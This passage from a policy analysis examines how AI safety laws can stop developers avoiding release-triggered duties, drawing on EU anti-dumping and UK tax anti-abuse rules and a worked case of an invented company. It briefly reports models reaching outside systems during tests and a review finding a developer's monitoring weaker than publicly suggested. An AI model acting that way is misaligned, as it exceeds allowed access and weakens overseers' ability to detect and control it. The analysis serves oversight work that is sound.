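In the stainless steel case, the EU's imports from Indonesia fell by almost 93%. Imports from Vietnam rose by 174% and imports from Taiwan by 49%, while both countries bought more Indonesian raw material. The Commission found that some of the processing mainly served to avoid the duty. It exempted six Taiwanese producers that had started before the original investigation and had not expanded since. Relying on incomplete data, it refused an exemption to one Vietnamese producer, and corrected the mistake only after the company went to court.

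The Commission uses the clause often. Puccio and Erbahar (2016), in *Circumvention of Anti-dumping*, counted 79 investigations between 1995 and 2013. They concerned 32 anti-dumping measures. The EU extended 22 of these measures, and the extensions covered about $2 billion in additional yearly imports. At the end of 2025, the EU had 147 anti-dumping measures in force and had extended them in 39 cases, according to the legal directory Chambers.

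An extension does not always end avoidance. The EU put a duty on Chinese coumarin, an organic chemical, in 1996. Imports from India and Thailand then replaced the Chinese ones, so the EU extended the duty to both countries in 2004. Imports from Indonesia and Malaysia rose next, and the EU extended the duty again in 2006. Direct imports from China recovered only after this second extension, with the duty still in force.

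Avoidance is hard to prove. Puccio and Erbahar explain that the Commission infers it largely from timing and then leaves companies to show another reason for the change. But a duty also causes honest buyers to switch suppliers. When the EU taxed Indian graphite electrodes in 2004, Chinese electrodes took their place. The trade figures looked like avoidance, although India had exported almost no electrodes to China that could have been sent on to Europe. A regulator could make the same mistake about a developer that happens to launch a restricted preview just after an AI law takes effect.

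#### The UK's tax rule

The *Finance Act 2013* created the UK's general anti-abuse rule, which covers income tax, corporation tax and several other taxes. HMRC, the tax authority, must first show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of an arrangement's main purposes. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's general anti-abuse rule* calls this a low threshold.

The second test, known as double reasonableness, is much harder to meet. HMRC must show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC fails this test if a reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable, even if the judge does not. Relevant factors include whether the steps were contrived, whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a gap in them. Graham Aaronson, whose report proposed the rule, wanted to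 give the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt, according to Tax Journal's *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (2012).

HMRC must get a non-binding opinion from an advisory panel before it makes a final decision to apply the rule. Stein (2022), in *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer’s Favour*, reports that the panel sided with HMRC in its first twenty published decisions. In the next one, on loans from companies to their owners, the panel concluded that the arrangement exploited a shortcoming in the law and ran against the law's policy but was still reasonable, according to Out-Law News (2022). In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), the panel again found against a scheme, which was for disguising pay.

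Twenty opinions out of 21 is a high success rate, but HMRC chooses which cases to refer and presumably avoids weak ones. The figures also don't measure how many schemes the rule deterred or how many HMRC never found.

#### Purpose, effect and the penalty

Two developers from an earlier example show how the tests differ: one admits nearly everyone who applies for its chatbot, and the other supplies only the hospitals for which it has tested its model. A pure effect test might cover both, since both have outside users and no safety report. A pure purpose test would spare the hospital supplier, but the regulator would need evidence of why the first developer asked people to apply. The following clause combines the two:

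> The regulator may treat an arrangement as a release if it gives outsiders substantially the same use of a covered model as a release would, unless the developer shows, from records made at the time, that it had a sufficient reason for the arrangement other than avoiding a duty.

The regulator only has to prove the effect, which it can often do by opening an account or asking customers. The developer then has to explain its reasons, because it knows them. If it says that requiring applications prevents misuse, its records should show that it checked applicants and refused some. The hospital supplier can produce its test results. Neither part of the clause covers purely internal use.

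The penalty also affects whether a general clause deters avoidance. In a simple model, Puccio and Erbahar assume that complying costs *t*, avoidance costs *c* and the authority detects avoidance with probability *p*. If a company that is caught has to pay only *t*, avoidance is profitable whenever *c* < *t*(1 − *p*). If it has to pay double, the condition is *c* < *t*(1 − 2*p*).

Suppose a safety report would cost a developer $10 million in delayed sales, restructuring its preview to avoid the report would cost $1 million, and the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing. If a developer that is caught only has to bear the original $10 million, avoidance saves it $4 million on average. With a double charge of $20 million, avoidance costs it an extra $1 million on average. The UK rule had no penalty of its own until 2016, when Parliament added one of 60% of the tax advantage. A 60% penalty here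 would still leave the developer $1 million better off on average by avoiding the duty.

### Objections and replies

General clauses are often vague. A commentary on Mondaq calls the drafting of the UK rule "obscure and difficult to interpret". In its 2012 consultation document, which TaxGuru reproduces, the government proposed a rule aimed at artificial and abusive schemes and warned that a different kind of rule could damage the certainty businesses need. Guidance with worked examples reduces the uncertainty further. Courts must take into account the parts of HMRC's guidance that the advisory panel has approved (HMRC, 2020). The Finance Act specifies the version in place when the taxpayer entered into the arrangement, so HMRC cannot rewrite the guidance afterwards to win a case.

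Vagueness matters more when penalties are heavy, because companies should be able to tell in advance what the law prohibits. Even an express exclusion may not protect them. Puccio and Erbahar note that the EU can extend anti-dumping duties to products that the original measure explicitly excluded, as a court confirmed in a case brought by BP. An AI law should therefore state whether its general clause can override a specific exemption.

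A drafter can also separate the duty from the penalty. The regulator would first declare that an arrangement counts as a release and set a date for the report, and could fine the developer only for missing that date. This gives developers fair warning, but it lets them try any arrangement once at little risk, and the calculation above is a reason to avoid that. One compromise is to allow an immediate fine only if the developer concealed the arrangement or repeated one that the regulator had already declared a release.

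Developers have good reasons to release dangerous models in stages, and a broad clause might discourage this. A company that wants defenders to have a hacking model first might not share it with them at all if sharing it triggered every duty for a public release. The effect depends on the duty. A reporting duty would have delayed Mythos Preview little, because Anthropic published a system card with it anyway. If the law required a licence, defenders might have to wait months while the regulator examined the model.

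The requirement to consider other reasons protects genuine safety measures, but developers may still worry that a regulator won't believe them. A safe harbour gives them more certainty:

> The general clause does not apply to a preview if, before the preview begins, the developer sends the regulator a confidential risk summary, its reasons for limiting access and a date for reviewing those limits.

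SB 53 uses a similar technique for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's incident-reporting rules. A developer that declares it will follow that standard complies with the state rules by meeting it, and breaks state law if it doesn't. An AI safe harbour could likewise make a developer's stated limits binding, so that a developer that announced a preview for twenty security firms could not quietly expand it to two thousand customers.

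An advance ruling gives a company an answer about one arrangement. Under Article 8(3) of the DMA, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to examine whether its planned measures would comply with certain obligations, though the Commission may decline. The Commission says it also uses continuing dialogue with companies to monitor compliance and attempts at circumvention. For AI, a ruling would have to come within weeks to be useful, and should bind the regulator only while the facts remain as the developer described them. A small regulator might struggle to meet that deadline. Publishing anonymised rulings would save other companies from asking the same question, but it would also show them which arrangements escape the law.

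Trade law could also be an obstacle. In 1988, Japan challenged an earlier version of the EU's anti-circumvention rules under the GATT, the main world trade agreement, and a dispute panel asked the EU to amend some of them. A later panel declined to rule on anti-circumvention because governments were still negotiating over it. An AI clause is easier to defend if it applies equally to domestic and foreign developers. A clause that presumed avoidance whenever a model was delivered through a foreign cloud company would invite a challenge.

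In the United States, a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code, although people cannot read weights as they read code. Forcing a company to publish a report can also restrict its speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain content. A confidential filing limited to facts about testing would probably be easier to defend than a public report containing the company's opinions about risk. Courts also demand clearer wording from laws that affect speech, so a general clause is riskier in these laws than in tax law.

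## Testing a draft and detecting avoidance

A drafter can find many gaps in a bill before it passes by inventing a company, giving it realistic figures and asking what its lawyers would advise. The company and clauses below are invented, and the clauses are kept simple so that each result depends on only a few words.

### One company, eight arrangements

Northmoor is a group of two companies under common control. Northmoor Labs, which trains AI models, had revenue of $420 million last year, and Northmoor Cloud, which rents out computers, had $230 million. The laboratory used 2×10^26 FLOP to train its best model, Tarn, and 3×10^25 FLOP to distil a smaller one, Tarn Mini, from it. It has about 3,000 business customers. The draft statute reads:

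> A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million last year shall publish a safety report before making a covered model available to a third party. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The statute applies to Northmoor Labs because the group's revenue is $650 million. Without the words "with its affiliates", the laboratory would be below the revenue threshold and the statute would cover nothing it did. Testing the draft on a company close to the thresholds can help show where coverage depends on a few words like these. The table applies the draft to eight arrangements, using the legal analysis from earlier sections.

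| What Northmoor Labs does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to Tarn to 3,000 businesses | Covered | The customers are third parties and can use the model |
| Gives 30 banks a preview, so that they can try Tarn on their own software and report faults | Covered | One third party is enough, and the draft has no exception for testing |
| Licenses a copy of Tarn to an unrelated cloud company, which sells access | Covered | The cloud company is a third party |
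| Gives access to Northmoor Cloud and nobody else | Unclear | The draft does not define "third party" |
| Has its engineers run Tarn for clients, who receive finished code | Unclear | The clients direct the work but have no access to the model |
| Reports on Tarn, trains it further and moves customers to the new version | Unclear | The draft has no test for when a changed model becomes a new one |
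| Lets only its own staff use Tarn, to design the next model | Not covered | There is no third party |
| Keeps Tarn in-house and sells Tarn Mini | Not covered | Customers never get Tarn, and Tarn Mini is below the compute threshold |

The unclear results are nearly as serious as the two definite gaps, because Northmoor can act on its own reading until a court rejects it. Drafters can find unclear results by having two lawyers fill in the table separately, one arguing for the company, and marking a result as unclear wherever they disagree.

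### The clause after one revision

Suppose the drafter tries to close all five gaps at once:

> The developer must publish a safety report before anyone, including its own staff and affiliates, uses a covered model or receives a copy of it for any purpose other than training or testing that model. A covered model counts as a new model after any further training.

API sales and the cloud company's copy remain covered. The next table lists the other six arrangements, and then four activities that few legislators would want to delay.

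| Conduct | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Preview for 30 banks | Covered | Unclear |
| Access for Northmoor Cloud only | Unclear | Covered |
| Engineers run Tarn for clients | Unclear | Covered |
| Further training after the report | Unclear | Covered |
| Staff use Tarn to design the next model | Not covered | Covered |
| Tarn stays in-house while Tarn Mini is on sale | Not covered | Covered for Tarn, not for Tarn Mini |
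| *Harmless:* an outside laboratory tests Tarn for dangerous abilities | Covered | Not covered |
| *Harmless:* staff use Tarn to translate the company newsletter | Not covered | Covered |
| *Harmless:* safety researchers use Tarn to look for planted flaws in a small model | Not covered | Covered |
| *Harmless:* Northmoor trains Tarn to refuse requests for poison recipes | Unclear | Covered |

The revision closes four gaps and part of a fifth. Northmoor would owe a report on Tarn before using it to write training examples for Tarn Mini, but not on Tarn Mini, the model its customers use. The revision also opens a gap, because the exception for testing that spares the outside laboratory gives Northmoor a new argument about the banks.

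The last row is the worst result. Northmoor would have to finish a new report before customers could get the safer version, so customers would keep using the more dangerous one until then. A third draft could require a report only after a material change and let developers report urgent fixes afterwards. It could also replace the public report with a confidential summary for internal use, as in the staged duties described earlier. Each change would need another test. It helps to list the harmless cases before revising the clause, because afterwards it is tempting to pick ones that the new wording spares.

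### Finding out when nothing is on sale

A regulator can discover the API sales by opening an account. If only Northmoor's staff use Tarn, someone inside the company has to tell the regulator about it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older US industries. Nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

#### Registration

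A regulator can use registration to learn which companies to watch. In New York, a large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The statement doesn't list the company's models, but the Department of Financial Services can require additional information. It could ask each company to list its models above the compute threshold and give the date staff first used each one for ordinary work.

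The system depends on companies filing. A developer that wrongly believes its revenue is just under $500 million will not appear on the register, and its absence may not look suspicious. The penalty is also light. A company of Northmoor's size that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, or about 0.06% of its revenue, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs and any legal fees. But officials can easily prove that a statement is missing once they know the company exists.

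#### Incident reports

An incident report can show that an unreleased model exists and what it could do. But a developer can report only the incidents it notices, and it may notice them late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. It found three and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, it found some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident from January.

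Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. If the January incident had met California's definition of a critical safety incident, the 15-day deadline would not have started until August, because it runs from discovery.

Outsiders can sometimes report what a developer misses. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The public can also file reports in New York, though the regulator may choose not to review them. These channels help when a model breaks into another company's systems, but not when its effects stay inside the company that developed it.

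#### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a developer's reasons, which the filings will not show. For example, an engineer at Northmoor might have an email in which a manager proposes extending the banks' preview so that no report is due. California bans retaliation against people who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to explain these rights and keep anonymous reporting channels. New York's law has no such protection.

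California's protection may not help the engineer either. Kwon and Casper describe it as limited to "covered employees", so it may not extend to everyone who sees the email. Lawful avoidance is also not in itself a catastrophic risk. A drafter who wants to learn of such avoidance could protect anyone who reports, in good faith, an arrangement meant to keep a model outside the law. Some of these reports would be mistaken, because employees often don't know why their company chose a particular contract.

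#### Information requests

A regulator with the power to request information can ask about arrangements that no form covers. If it writes to many companies at once, as the EU did in 2026, it can also compare their answers. A register makes this power more useful by showing officials whom to ask.

The wording of a question matters almost as much as the power to ask it. If officials ask "Do you use unreleased models extensively?", a developer can dispute what "extensively" means. A request for the dates on which training ended, staff began ordinary work with the model and the first outsider gained access gives officials answers they can check against access logs and invoices. A developer could still lie, but it would have to make a false statement rather than exploit a vague term.

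#### Audits under the White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They later agreed to these deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

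- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Unlike duties triggered by release, these start on calendar dates, so a company cannot postpone them by keeping a model in-house. But the auditors have no deadline, and a company that withdrew would break a promise rather than a law. An audit's findings also depend on its terms. If Northmoor hired an auditor to examine only the products it sells, the auditor might learn nothing about its internal use of Tarn.

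Laws requiring audits have been harder to pass. California's legislature left SB 1047's yearly independent audit requirement out of SB 53, and Illinois's yearly audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

#### Carnegie's proposals for California

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) in November to guide implementation of SB 53. Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They want California to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also call for a response to fully automated AI research, which could take place almost entirely in-house.

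Kwon and Casper doubt that SB 53 provides for verification, because they find no independent mechanism for it in the law. The two views are compatible if California still has to build such a mechanism, which is roughly what Carnegie recommends.

Better verification would show whether a company's account of its models is accurate, but it depends on the few people who can judge the evidence. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives developers' filings, and another has joined Anthropic. Verification also starts from something the company has already disclosed, so by itself it may not uncover a model that nobody has mentioned.

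### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can learn with different kinds of access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the company's review process before internal deployment. It covers "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and in mid-July was in use only inside the company. Readers therefore learned about a model that had not met California's release trigger.

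In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that readers of the public version could not see also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

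The reviewers could not rule out misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The most important limit for a regulator concerned about avoidance is that they worked solely from the internal version of the report, so they could not independently check whether it was complete. If Anthropic had left a model out, the review would probably have left it out too.

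In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported much broader access that same month. The table compares the October review with one from before the change in access and one from after it. In the earlier one, a preliminary assessment in September, METR (2026) examined how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, ahead of the model's release. In the later one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

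| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of API access | Review and edit it |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it; it did neither |
| November, research speed | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

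METR, which had broader access, agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what the public and private versions of the risk report said about research speed. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". From its figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

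The public could not check most of this. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for a reviewer worried about the pace of AI. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A statute that provides for outside review should give reviewers the same right. It should also let them identify models from computing and access records, so they do not have to rely on the developer's list.

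### Signs that a trigger is failing

A regulator can look for patterns across the industry without inspecting a particular company. Each pattern below has an innocent explanation that officials should consider first.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between first internal use and public release grows well beyond the two months METR estimated in early 2026 | Dates in information requests and system cards | Longer safety testing |
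| A preview keeps adding customers or passes its planned end date | Partner announcements and contracts | Safeguards are not ready |
| Several companies that could train larger models stop just below a compute threshold | Notifications and published training figures | Smaller models are cheaper to run |
| Version numbers rise but no new safety report appears | Catalogues and developers' websites | The changes are minor |
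| An incident report names a model with no release report | Incident filings | The model was still in testing |
| Clients pay for work done by a model that nobody can buy | Accounts and client contracts | Staff do most of the work |
| Contracts exclude a territory, but customers there keep paying | Invoices and access logs | Resellers ignore the terms |

The second sign can be misleading, as it was for Claude Mythos. Access to Mythos was still restricted seven months after the first preview, but the restriction was not keeping the underlying model outside release-based duties, because Fable was on sale to the public.

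A developer's published framework can also show signs of avoidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an accusation by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the company may have described how it manages internal risk without committing itself to much, and an official could find that out by reading the document, before any incident.

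Comparing companies above and below the law's revenue threshold can help a regulator distinguish avoidance from ordinary commercial change. Suppose the typical preview lasted eight weeks before the law took effect and thirty weeks afterwards. If previews became just as long at companies below the threshold, the likely cause is something that affected everyone, such as new security concerns. If they grew only at companies above it, the law is a more likely cause, though larger companies may also have more dangerous models. The comparison requires figures from before the law took effect, so the regulator should start collecting them as soon as the bill passes.
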